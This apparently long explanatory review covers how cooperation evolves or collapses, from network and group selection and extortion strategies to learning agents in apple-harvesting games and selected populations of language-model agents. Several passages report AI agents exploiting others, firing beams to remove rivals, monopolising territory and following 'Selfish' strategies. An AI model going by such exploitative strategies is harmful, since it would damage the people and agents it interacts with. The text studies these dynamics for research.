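On a network, cooperators can form clusters in which they receive most of the help they give. Each cooperator loses c for every neighbour it helps. The rule b/c > number of neighbours applies when a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant place in proportion to their fitness.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, compared this with two other ways of updating strategies. If an agent instead considers both its own strategy and its neighbours' when deciding what to play next, b/c must exceed the number of neighbours plus two for selection to favour cooperation. If a successful agent reproduces first and its copy then replaces a random neighbour, selection doesn't favour cooperation at any ratio. Under that rule, a cooperator's offspring replace the neighbours it helped, whereas agents competing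 for a vacancy need not have helped each other. So knowing the shape of a network isn't enough to predict whether it protects cooperation.

Networks can help defectors survive too. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) reviews a public goods game on a square grid, where each player belongs to five overlapping groups of five. At an intermediate selection intensity, cooperators survive if the multiplier is above 3.74, although they would need more than 5 in a large well-mixed population. But they don't eliminate the defectors until the multiplier exceeds 5.49. Movement can also remove the benefit of structure. In *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025), the condition for cooperation returns to its well-mixed value if agents migrate very often or move at the same rate whatever their surroundings.

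### Is group selection something different?

In Nowak's model of group selection, agents reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and their offspring stay in the same group. A full group sometimes splits in two, and another group, chosen at random, dies so the number of groups stays constant. Defectors do better than cooperators inside every mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. With a hundred groups, cooperation can win if b/c exceeds 2 when groups hold up to 100 agents, or 6 when they hold up to 500, so b = 3 and c = 1 is enough in the first case but not the second. Migration raises the required ratio by the average number of migrants a group accepts during its lifetime.

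An agent in this model can disappear because its group died, even if the agent itself was doing well. Biologists have long disagreed about whether this departs from individual selection. Some hold that altruism can't evolve without kin selection, and that group selection is another way of describing kin selection. On this view, cooperative groups succeed because their members share a strategy, so help goes to agents that count as relatives in the mathematics. Nowak's own algebra lends some support to this view. If m is the number of groups and n their maximum size, replacing relatedness with m/(m + n) turns the kin selection rule into the group selection rule.

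Defenders of group selection, such as the biologists E. O. Wilson and Bert Hölldobler, regard it as an equally valid explanation. It tracks the spread of defectors within groups and the success of cooperative groups over others, two opposing processes that a single relatedness figure hides. Its equivalence to kin selection has limits, however. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* confirms the equivalence for linear games, where altruists can invade exactly when Hamilton's rule is met, but argues that one of the most widely used methods for analysing kin selection gives wrong answers in some realistic nonlinear cases.

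Fletcher and Doebeli think much of the dispute comes from confusing ways of accounting for fitness with causes. In their view, altruists need to receive enough help, but it can come from individuals that don't carry the same gene. They illustrate this with imaginary bacteria in which either of two unrelated genes can switch on production of a shared enzyme. Carriers of one gene could benefit from carriers of the other, and altruism could evolve without kinship between them. Supporters of kin selection can reply that modern versions of their theory cover any correlation between interacting individuals, as Nowak acknowledges. But then "kin selection" means little more than assortment, and the claim that altruism requires it becomes nearly true by definition.

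For linear games, the dispute seems to be mostly about how to account for the same fitness effects. The causes of cooperation still matter to anyone who wants to preserve it. If cooperation depends on unsuccessful groups dying out, rescuing those groups would undermine it, even if every agent kept the same partners.

Competition between groups doesn't always favour full cooperation either. Some groups, like the yeast mixtures that MacLean and colleagues studied, are most productive with a few defectors. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) shows that competition between such groups favours a mixture of cooperators and defectors, unless members interact with their own type often enough to make fully cooperative groups the most productive.

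### Who pays for punishment?

Punishment can make defection unprofitable, but it also lowers the punishers' payoffs. Suppose that in the four-player public goods game with k = 2, each punisher gives up 0.1 to reduce a defector's payoff by 0.3. A defector facing three punishers earns 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, less than the 2 it would have earned by contributing. The three punishers earn 1.4 each, compared with 1.5 if they had not punished.

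If an agent that contributes but never punishes replaces one punisher, the defector earns 1.9, so the fines are still just enough to deter it. The new agent earns 1.5, more than the punishers' 1.4, because it benefits from the deterrence without giving up any payoff to punish. Selection therefore replaces punishers with agents like this one. Once only one punisher is left, the defector earns 2.2, again more than it would by contributing. Without defectors, punishers and other contributors earn the same, so punishers can disappear by drift. Punishment creates a second public goods problem, because enforcement is itself a public good.

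For this reason, Nowak doesn't count punishment as a separate mechanism. The evolutionary models of punishment available in 2006 all relied on something else, such as reputation, a network or competition between groups, to make punishing worthwhile. For instance, punishers might receive more help from observers, or their groups might outlast others. Punishment could then raise cooperation above what the other mechanism would achieve alone.

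Refusing to help is a sanction that requires less sacrifice. The refuser keeps c, so the problem of who makes the sacrifice mostly disappears, provided justified refusals don't count as wrong under the group's norm. Nowak also mentions games that players can decline to join. In these games some cooperation usually persists, although its level rises and falls in cycles. Researchers have studied the related case of trained agents that choose their partners, and have tested sanctions and reputations in populations of language-model agents.

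### Does cleverer exploitation win?

Press and Dyson (2012) discovered a much subtler way to exploit others than always defecting, which they describe in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. In their game, the same two players play each other indefinitely. Each round, they earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

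They called their strategies zero-determinant strategies, after the mathematics they used to find them. With one of these, a player can enforce a fixed relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. An extortion strategy uses this to claim an unfair share. Call the amount by which a player's payoff exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, its surplus. The strategy below makes the extortioner's average surplus three times its opponent's:

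| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating | Change from its last move | Its surplus minus three times the opponent's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is the extortioner's chance of cooperating now minus its last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Its rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling over a long game, so these changes must average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so that column also averages zero. Over the long run, the extortioner's surplus is therefore three times the opponent's.

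The opponent can refuse by always defecting, but then both earn only 1 per round. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which gives it about 1.91 and the extortioner about 3.73. Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that improved its payoff in small steps against a harsher extortioner, with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94.

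However, the "evolutionary opponent" in their title is a single player adjusting its strategy, while the extortioner's strategy stays fixed. In a population under selection, successful extortioners also have to play against copies of themselves. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed how much difference this makes. They took a zero-determinant strategy that forces every opponent's average payoff to 2 and matched it against win-stay lose-shift. It earned about 2.45 to its opponent's 2, so it won every direct contest. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two players using the zero-determinant strategy hold each other to 2. If a share x of the population uses the zero-determinant strategy, the average payoffs are

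zero-determinant: 2x + 2.45(1 − x)

win-stay lose-shift: 2x + 3(1 − x)

Win-stay lose-shift earns more at every mix, and the strategy that wins each contest goes extinct. Simulations with 1,024 agents gave the same result.

Extortioners do even worse against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so two of them eventually get stuck there and earn 1 each. An extortioner also earns only 1 against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat always ends up with the same average payoff as its partner, and the extortioner's surplus is three times its partner's, so both conditions hold only if each player earns 1. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each if they make no mistakes, so extortioners cannot invade a population of them.

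Unconditional cooperators are easier victims. A rare extortioner among them earns 3.73 while they earn about 3, so extortion spreads. But a rare unconditional cooperator among extortioners earns 1.91 while the extortioners earn about 1, so extortion can't take over completely. With only these two strategies, the population settles at about 44% extortioners, and both strategies earn about 2.5 on average.

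Exploiters could escape their weakness by recognising one another. Adami and Hintze considered agents that use a zero-determinant strategy against outsiders but cooperate with their own kind. These agents can displace unconditional defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to cooperate with their own kind, the threshold rises to 69%. Adami and Hintze expected any such advantage to be short-lived, since others could copy the signal or learn to detect it. Still, recognition can be effective. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) studied contests between all pairs of 164 strategies and trained several more by artificial evolution. Some of the trained strategies developed "handshakes", sequences of moves that identify a partner as one of their own, and the strategies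 that best resisted invasion relied on them.

### Generosity, and how cooperation can collapse again

The same mathematics also allows generous strategies. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied these in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a repeated exchange with b = 3 and c = 1, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round. If the average payoffs fall below 2, the generous player's payoff falls further than its opponent's. A generous player therefore never does better than its opponent head to head, but it can still prevail in a population because generous players cooperate fully with each other.

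A strategy that is too generous will fail because it is too easy to exploit. In a population of N agents under weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement if the opponent's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of its own, which is about 51% for 100 agents.

In simulations restricted to zero-determinant strategies, populations of 100 agents that began with extortionate strategies evolved towards generous ones. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed all strategies that depend on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous zero-determinant strategies as expected by chance. Very small populations are an exception. With only two agents, neither ever plays a copy of itself, and selection depends only on how their scores compare.

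These results assume that the payoffs of the game stay fixed. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) let selection act on payoffs as well as strategies. Mutations could raise the benefit of cooperation only by raising its cost too. In one set of simulations, the benefit was always 1.25 times the cost plus 1.75, so a cost of 1 gave a benefit of 3. Cooperative strategies dominated the population at first, so mutations that raised both benefit and cost increased agents' payoffs, and selection favoured them. At a cost of 5, the benefit is 8, and mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 per round instead of 2, but the ratio of benefit to cost has fallen from 3 to 1.6.

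As the ratio falls, fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion. One such strategy continues cooperation once it is established, but cooperates only half the time after being exploited. At a ratio of 3, it can resist invasion with almost any probability of resuming cooperation after mutual defection. At 1.6, that probability must be below 30%. Defectors eventually took over, even though the game continued indefinitely and the reward for mutual cooperation kept growing. The average payoff often fell too. Han and colleagues instead raised the stakes by multiplying every payoff by the same number, which leaves the ratio unchanged.

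Whether cooperation collapses depends on which mutations are possible. Cooperation remained stable if mutations raised its benefit without changing its cost. In some simulations where costs rose faster than benefits, cooperative strategies became more common even though cooperating became less rewarding. In another version, an exploited cooperator could evolve to recover part of the benefit it had lost. Cooperation collapsed as before, but the few remaining cooperators then evolved to recover more and more of that benefit. This turned the prisoner's dilemma into a snowdrift game, and most populations ended up with strategies that alternate between cooperating and defecting.

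## What happened when learning agents pursued only their own reward?

In most evolutionary models, the modeller writes the strategies and selection only determines which ones spread. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and elsewhere studied similar dilemmas with agents that had to learn for themselves to exploit or show restraint. These agents were tiny neural networks, far less capable than today's systems, but the experiments are still useful because they often compared groups that differed in a single feature, such as whether agents could choose their partners.

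### Twelve agents and a field of apples

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents on a grid where apples grew. Agents earned reward only by collecting apples. The chance that an empty spot grew a new apple depended on how many apples remained within two squares: 10% per time step with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. Once agents stripped a patch, it therefore stayed bare until the map reset, after 1,000 steps. Each agent learned separately, from its own view of the map and the apples it collected. It could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, with no direct effect on either agent's reward.

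At first the agents wandered at random and picked up any apples they came across, which left plenty to regrow. Then they got better at finding apples. After about 900 episodes they could strip the map, and the harvest collapsed. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they had moved at random, and no apples were left by about halfway through the episode.

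A lone agent on a small map learned to leave enough apples for regrowth. Agents in a group have less reason to do so because others take some of the apples that regrow. Suppose sparing one apple leads to three more later. A lone agent will collect all three, but one of twelve equally fast agents can expect only a quarter of an apple, so it does better to eat the first one now. That quarter is the k/n of the public goods game, with k = 3 and n = 12.

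After about 1,500 episodes the harvest began to recover and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam rather than to show restraint. They did so first when apples were scarce and later when apples were plentiful too. With several agents out of the game at any time, the rest could harvest freely without exhausting the apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' final behaviour was much less sustainable.

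In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent learned to hold a small territory, keep the others out and harvest sustainably inside it, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve had beams, returns were much more unequal on maps where walls created regions with a single entrance, because those regions were easy to guard. The first agent to learn how to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Its advantage eventually faded on a map with equally rich regions, but on a map where one region was richer than the rest, the others never caught up.

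Shooting the beam was also a dilemma. Late in training, an agent got a higher return from a policy that used it, whatever the others did, but the average return was highest when seven agents did not use it.

Later studies have reproduced the collapse more reliably than the recovery. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) ran ten agents in Harvest, a version of this game that also has a beam. When the agents learned only from their own apples, the average return peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) used a newer learning algorithm, and purely selfish learners achieved half the total return of agents that also valued what happened to others.

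Learners can also cooperate by mistake. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, Mintz and Fu (2024) had five agents play a public goods game in which each contribution cost 1 and returned 0.9 to every member, including the contributor. An agent always earned 0.1 more by defecting, yet with some learning settings the agents contributed 85% of the time. The difference was easy to miss because an agent's payoff depended mostly on what the other four did. They then added births and deaths, with more successful agents leaving more offspring. In the game they examined, faster turnover either raised contributions or made no difference, depending on how much the agents explored.

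### Can evolution supply a motive to cooperate?

The twelve harvesters never reproduced, so their collapse came from learning rather than selection. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) combined learning and selection in a version of Harvest and a second game, Cleanup, each with five players at a time. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only while a separate body of water is clean enough. Waste builds up in the water, and removing it earns no reward, so each agent would do best to stay in the field while others clean.

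The agents changed on two timescales. Within its lifetime, each agent learned by reinforcement, but apples were only part of its reward. The rest came from a tiny neural network, the reward network, whose inputs were the five players' recent earnings, with an apple counting half as much after about 27 steps. Depending on the network's settings, other players' apples could add to an agent's reward, reduce it or have no effect.

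The reward network changed only through evolution, on a slower timescale than learning. Successful members of a population of 50 replaced less successful ones, with small random mutations. Fitness was a running average of apples collected minus penalties from a fining beam, and did not include the internal reward. An evolved motive could help because the benefits of cleaning arrive late and go mostly to others. An agent that finds other players' apples rewarding has a reason to clean even if its own harvest never gives it one.

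Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements:

| Who played together | Reward network | What decided its spread | Total return of the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random agents | None | – | About 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
| Random agents | One per agent | The agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Similarly cooperative agents | None | – | Same as random agents without a network |
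| Similarly cooperative agents | One per agent | The agent's own return | Very high in both games |
| Random agents | One shared by all five | The group's total return | About equally high |

Matching agents at random and giving each its own network is the simplest case of individual selection. Each agent's motives spread or disappeared depending on how much reward that agent earned, and the networks tended to become selfish. In Harvest, these agents also fined each other more than agents with a shared network did.

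Assortative matching also selected agents by individual success, because it used the same criterion for copying. But the experimenters ranked the agents by recent cooperation and grouped those of similar rank, so cleaners mostly shared the apples with other cleaners. The theory of assortment predicts that cooperation can spread under these conditions. In Cleanup, an agent could not easily rank as cooperative without cooperating, because the ranking counted the steps it had spent cleaning. In Harvest, the ranking treated a below-average return as a sign of cooperation, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also have ranked as cooperative.

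Yet assortment did not help without a reward network, probably because learning kept undoing the cooperation. An agent could inherit a habit of cleaning, since successful agents' learned behaviour was copied too, but it then kept learning from its own apples, which gave it no reason to clean. It would probably lose the habit before selection could spread it. Learning could not erase a motive in the reward network.

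The arrangement with a shared network selected the agents' motives for the group's success rather than the individual's. For each episode, the experimenters drew one reward network, gave it to all five players and scored it by the group's total return. The networks that chose the agents' moves still competed on individual returns. The arrangement did as well as assortative matching, and as well as a hand-designed aversion to inequality from earlier research, and it didn't require anyone to identify the cooperators.

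This setup differs from plain individual selection because the players share a reward network and the network is credited with the group's total return. The sharing may explain most of the result. If all five players have the same network, the group's total return is also the total for that network's carriers. Crediting the network with the return of one randomly chosen carrier would produce the same ranking on average, but with more noise. A selfish network also cannot exploit a generous one if the two never play in the same group.

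The reported uncertainty reflects differences among agents in a population rather than among repeated runs, so it is hard to say how often a rerun would give the same result. The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, agents evolved a more complex network with two opposing terms, perhaps because they also had to discourage each other from overharvesting.

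Mohamed and colleagues dropped Wang and colleagues' assumption that agents know exactly what everyone else earns. Their agents learned to predict their own rewards, then used the same predictions to estimate how well others were doing. These estimates were enough for the agents to cooperate in both games, although agents that saw the true rewards produced more in Harvest.

Their results also suggest a problem for individual selection. In Cleanup, the most productive group consisted of agents that saw each other's rewards and valued them. It collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Selection by individual return would discard the cleaners and copy the agents that collected the apples. A group of inequality-averse agents divided both the cleaning and the apples almost equally, but collected about 12% fewer apples. None of the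 language models tested on versions of these games in *OpenSocialJax* (2026) fully resolved either dilemma.

### Choosing partners

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents chose their own partners for a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent received a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it received 4 and the other received nothing. In every round, each agent chose a partner, who could not refuse. The choosing agent could see only what each candidate had done in its most recent game. Agents were rewarded only for the games, not for their choice of partner. Since an agent's move could depend only on its partner's last action, it had four strategies to learn: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and the reverse of tit-for-tat.

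With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner choice, they also began by defecting. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, but mainly to exploit them. Cooperators therefore played more often and had more chances to meet an agent that would cooperate back. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to defect against exploiters, and exploitation declined. By 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and after about 15,000, most agents played something like tit-for-tat.

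Tit-for-tat restrained the defectors, but unconditional cooperators earned the most reward before cooperation stabilised. When a tit-for-tat player punished a defector, the punishment went on the player's own record and made others less likely to choose that player in the next round. Reputation rules that treat every refusal to help as bad create the same problem.

Selection could bring back the usual problem with punishment. If users had copied the top-earning agents, unconditional cooperators might have replaced the tit-for-tat players that protected them, and defectors could then have returned.

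The outcome also depended on how often the agents explored by making a random move, which they did in 5% of decisions about whether to cooperate. With more exploration, the population went through the same stages faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little, it failed to reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, a 2023 study of punishment and partner selection, notes another limitation, that an agent's reputation consisted only of its latest action. A more capable exploiter could cooperate just before others chose their partners and defect afterwards.

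Wu and Silva gave their agents richer reputations, built from what other agents had seen and passed on. In a prisoner's dilemma with random groups, agents without reputations consistently defected, while agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds. In Harvest, reputations raised the average return from about 50 to more than 110. But these agents no longer pursued only the game's rewards, because at every step they also received a bonus equal to their own reputation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma gained an agent exactly 1 per round, the same as the bonus for a perfect reputation. No group had access to reputations without the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the information alone would have been enough.

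Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got selfish learners to cooperate without reputations or partner choice. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half against another learner and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy, and had to work out the type of opponent from its behaviour. Agents that trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that knew from the start what kind of opponent they faced.

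Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion. An agent that faces many unknown opponents learns to adapt during a game, and an extortioner can exploit that adaptation. In separate tests of each step, a new agent first learned to extort an adaptive agent that was no longer being trained. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation. Fixed extortion strategies get stuck in mutual defection when they meet, but these agents could still influence each other and learn.

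### Selection without a reward

All of these experiments needed someone to define a reward, but in the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray ran one that didn't. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* describes his system, Tierra, a block of computer memory full of short programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for space and processor time. His first program was 80 instructions long. Programs that copied themselves more successfully became more common.

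When conditions favoured small programs, parasites evolved. These had no working copy procedure and ran a neighbour's instead, according to the *ECOLOGY* section of Ray's notes on Tierra. One was only 45 instructions long. Some hosts evolved immunity, and parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs, which Ray called *hyper-parasites*, captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves.

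The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, which left a community of close relatives. A cooperative type, the *social hyper-parasites*, then took over. They could copy themselves only in clusters, where control of the processor passed from one program to the next. Ray (1995) describes *cheaters*, programs of 27 instructions that settled between the cooperators and captured control as it passed. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger.

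Tierra is an early demonstration that selection can produce exploiters without learning, intentions or a reward for exploitation. But its design made exploitation easy by letting any program run its neighbours' code. The cooperators were also vulnerable because they passed on control without checking which program received it. Communities of evolving programs can also form mutualistic relationships, which Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) list alongside parasitism.

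In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated agents controlled by neural networks in a world that also ran without rewards or resets. The world was a grid of 400 by 200 squares that held up to 1,000 agents and ran for a million time steps. Agents lost energy over time and regained it by eating plants. The plants spread mainly to squares next to other plants, and a few appeared at random. An agent that kept its energy high enough for 140 steps produced a slightly mutated copy of itself on its own square. The networks had some memory, but their weights changed only through evolution, not during an agent's lifetime.

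Restraint appeared, but not reliably, and three of the five runs collapsed. Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from one of the surviving runs and tested each alone in small areas with few or many plants. Nine ate less readily when plants were abundant, staying nearby while the plants spread. At most two or three would have passed the statistical test for this behaviour by chance. The other 41 did not adjust their eating this way, and Hamon and colleagues identify them with the travellers seen in the full world, which mostly moved in straight lines and ate whatever they came across. In the other surviving run, most agents were travellers and restraint was rare.

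The best explanation for the difference is where the plants grew. In the first run, large patches survived, especially in the corners of the map. An agent that settled beside one and ate slowly had a steady food supply, and its offspring were born there too. In the second run the patches were gone, and waiting beside an isolated plant had little benefit. Patches made restraint worthwhile, but they survived only if agents already showed some restraint. This resembles the threshold games in which the starting mix determines whether contributors persist.

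A well-fed agent probably also lost little by leaving a plant uneaten. One plant made up for 40 steps of energy loss, and eating at full energy added nothing. To reproduce, an agent needed enough energy, but it didn't need more than its rivals. In the apple games, every additional apple added to an agent's reward.

Hamon and colleagues suggested that kin selection might be involved, since a parent that ate less left more for offspring nearby. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested a related idea in a similar world. Agents could give a plant's worth of energy to a neighbour, and this feeding evolved even though it did nothing for the giver's own survival or reproduction. Feeding was more common where it did more to help infants survive, and there agents also directed more of it to their own offspring.

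Taylor-Davies and colleagues then stopped agents from recognising which neighbours were their offspring. This weakened the link between how much infants benefited from feeding and how much feeding evolved. Placing newborns at random locations weakened that link considerably more, so living near relatives mattered more than recognising them. Cooperation is much easier to evolve when parents feed near-identical copies of themselves than when it requires restraint among strangers.

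Selection for individual survival can also directly favour social motives. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey and predators inherited their reward functions from their parents. Most prey evolved something like fear of predators, and in some cases prey also evolved a reward for seeing other prey, which encouraged them to form groups. This reward need not be altruistic, because joining a group may protect the animal itself.

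### What separated collapse from cooperation?

Agents failed most clearly when they shared an open field or met at random, and so could not influence who benefited from their restraint. Cooperation or sustainable harvesting became possible when more of the benefit went to the agent itself, its offspring or other cooperators. These mechanisms differ in how easily an exploiter could defeat them. The ranking in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from experimenters who could see everything the agents did, whereas partner choice relied on a single visible action. Territory worked without any knowledge of past behaviour, as long as agents could keep others out, but it made the outcome more unequal.

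Each of these features worked only under certain conditions. Matching cooperators with each other did not increase cooperation until the agents could inherit a motive that learning did not erase. Partner choice at first helped exploiters find victims, and supported cooperation only after agents had learned to retaliate.

The evidence about selection itself is narrower, because the harvesters and the agents that chose partners learned but were not selected. In the most direct test, agents' motives evolved through selection on individual return, and cooperation emerged under assortative matching but not under random matching. That test covers only two games and one way of building agents.

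How an agent's success is measured may matter as much as which agents it interacts with. An agent that survives as long as it does well enough can show some restraint, while an agent that must outperform its rivals has a reason to take every apple. Hamon and colleagues' world fits this idea, but it is weak support because there were three collapses in five runs. Even in that world, a lineage that reproduced faster would spread.

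## What happens when populations of language-model agents undergo selection?

The agents in the apple games had to learn exploitation or restraint from scratch by trial and error, but language models are trained on text that describes both. When prompted for a prisoner's dilemma strategy, a language model can immediately write tit-for-tat and explain why it works. Selection in a population of such agents therefore acts on strategies that are fairly sophisticated from the start.

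### Advice passed down in a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve agents, all using the same model, each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give away any part of what they had, and their partners received twice that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and the pairings prevented them from repaying each other directly. A donor could see how much its partner had given in the previous round, how much the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three steps back. The agents would end with an average of 30,720 units each if everyone always gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything.

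After each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy by modifying theirs. This continued for ten generations.

Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hardly changed with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened by giving 20%, while one from the tenth opened by giving 6%. The corresponding Claude examples opened by giving 40% and 62%.

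Even Claude's agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs enough initial generosity to avoid mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish this, but it would fit the games in which the starting mix determines whether cooperation survives.

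In another version, donors could also punish their partners by giving up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of their partner's. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, a handful of times across all the runs, but ended up richer on average than without punishment. The threat of punishment may explain the improvement, but Claude's runs varied so much that it could also be chance.

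It is also unclear how much of Claude's success came from selection. In six generations of its best run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with two generations in GPT-4o's best run. But Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. In Price equation terms, the change may have come largely from copying rather than from the covariance between generosity and success, so a Claude population might have become more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

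Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this problem and suggest testing newcomers against a fixed background population. Pilgrim and colleagues added the neutral condition to their market experiment to address the same problem. Agents in the donor game, unlike those in the market, knew the rules and knew that the richest half would survive, so a newcomer could reason out a better strategy instead of inheriting one.

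GPT-4o agents sometimes keep cooperating under selection. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes 50 GPT-4o agents that played repeated prisoner's dilemmas on networks for 100 generations. Their strategies were written as prompts, which replicated and mutated. Cooperation persisted on every type of network tested and in English, French and Hindi, although its stability varied. Unlike the donors, these agents met the same partners repeatedly.

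### How 512 users copied one another

Willis and colleagues studied much larger populations in 2026 in their public goods, collective risk and common-pool games. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to design strategies under either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" instruction. Each instruction used four different words so that the results would not depend on any single word. The Collective words included "altruistic" and "prosocial", and the Selfish ones included "opportunistic" and "self-interested".

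Each model described a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a program. The researchers collected 512 programs for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total. During a game, a program had access to how many of the others had cooperated in each earlier round, but not which ones.

Two typical GPT-5.4 Mini programs for the public goods game show what the instructions produced. The Collective program contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half the group does. The Selfish program defects in the first and last rounds. In between, it contributes only after a sustained run of rounds in which at least half of the others contributed, and it stops permanently after two bad rounds in a row. If every member of a group runs the Selfish program, none of them ever contributes.

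The simulated population had 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In each generation, users formed random groups of either 4 or 64 and played several games of 20 rounds. Each user then compared payoffs with another user chosen at random and copied that user's setup with a probability given by the Fermi rule with β = 1. Each user also had a 0.25% chance of switching to a different model at random, and the same chance of switching instruction. Willis and colleagues ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size, and averaged the last 100 generations.

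Users copied a model and an instruction, not a specific program. Someone who switched to Selfish GPT got a random program from the Selfish GPT set. Selection therefore depended mainly on each set's average performance, and users could not copy the code of an unusually effective exploiter.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Collective users in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Collective users in groups of 64 |
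| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Welfare here runs from 0% for the lowest total payoff possible in the game to 100% for the highest. In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was very low. In the collective risk game it was 23%, no better than universal defection, since a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores about 24%. Universal defection scores above 0% because the lowest total occurs when a group falls one contributor short and all its contributions are wasted.

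Small groups had a much larger share of Collective users than the one-round theory predicts. In the public goods game with groups of four, the share was 40%. If Collective users always contributed and Selfish users never did, imitation and random switching would balance at only about 2%. The programs respond to what others do, so Collective users can sustain cooperation when enough of them meet and stop contributing when too few do.

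This also helps explain why group size matters so much. Suppose 40% of users run GPT's typical Collective program and the rest never contribute. About 52% of groups of four then have enough Collective users for their programs to keep contributing, but only about 7% of groups of 64 do. The share of Collective users varies much more among small random groups than among large ones, which nearly all have a share close to the population's 40%.

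Willis and colleagues attribute the result in small groups to group selection, since some groups happen to consist entirely of Collective users and do very well. They expected this effect to depend partly on luck in who meets whom, which averages out as users play more games. But the outcomes hardly changed when they increased the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, so this luck seems to matter less than the average payoff across all the groups a user might join.

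### What each mixture does to a group

Willis and colleagues also tested each model's programs without selection. They formed groups of 4 to 256 players with every possible split between Collective and Selfish programs from the same model, and measured welfare in 200 random samples of each split.

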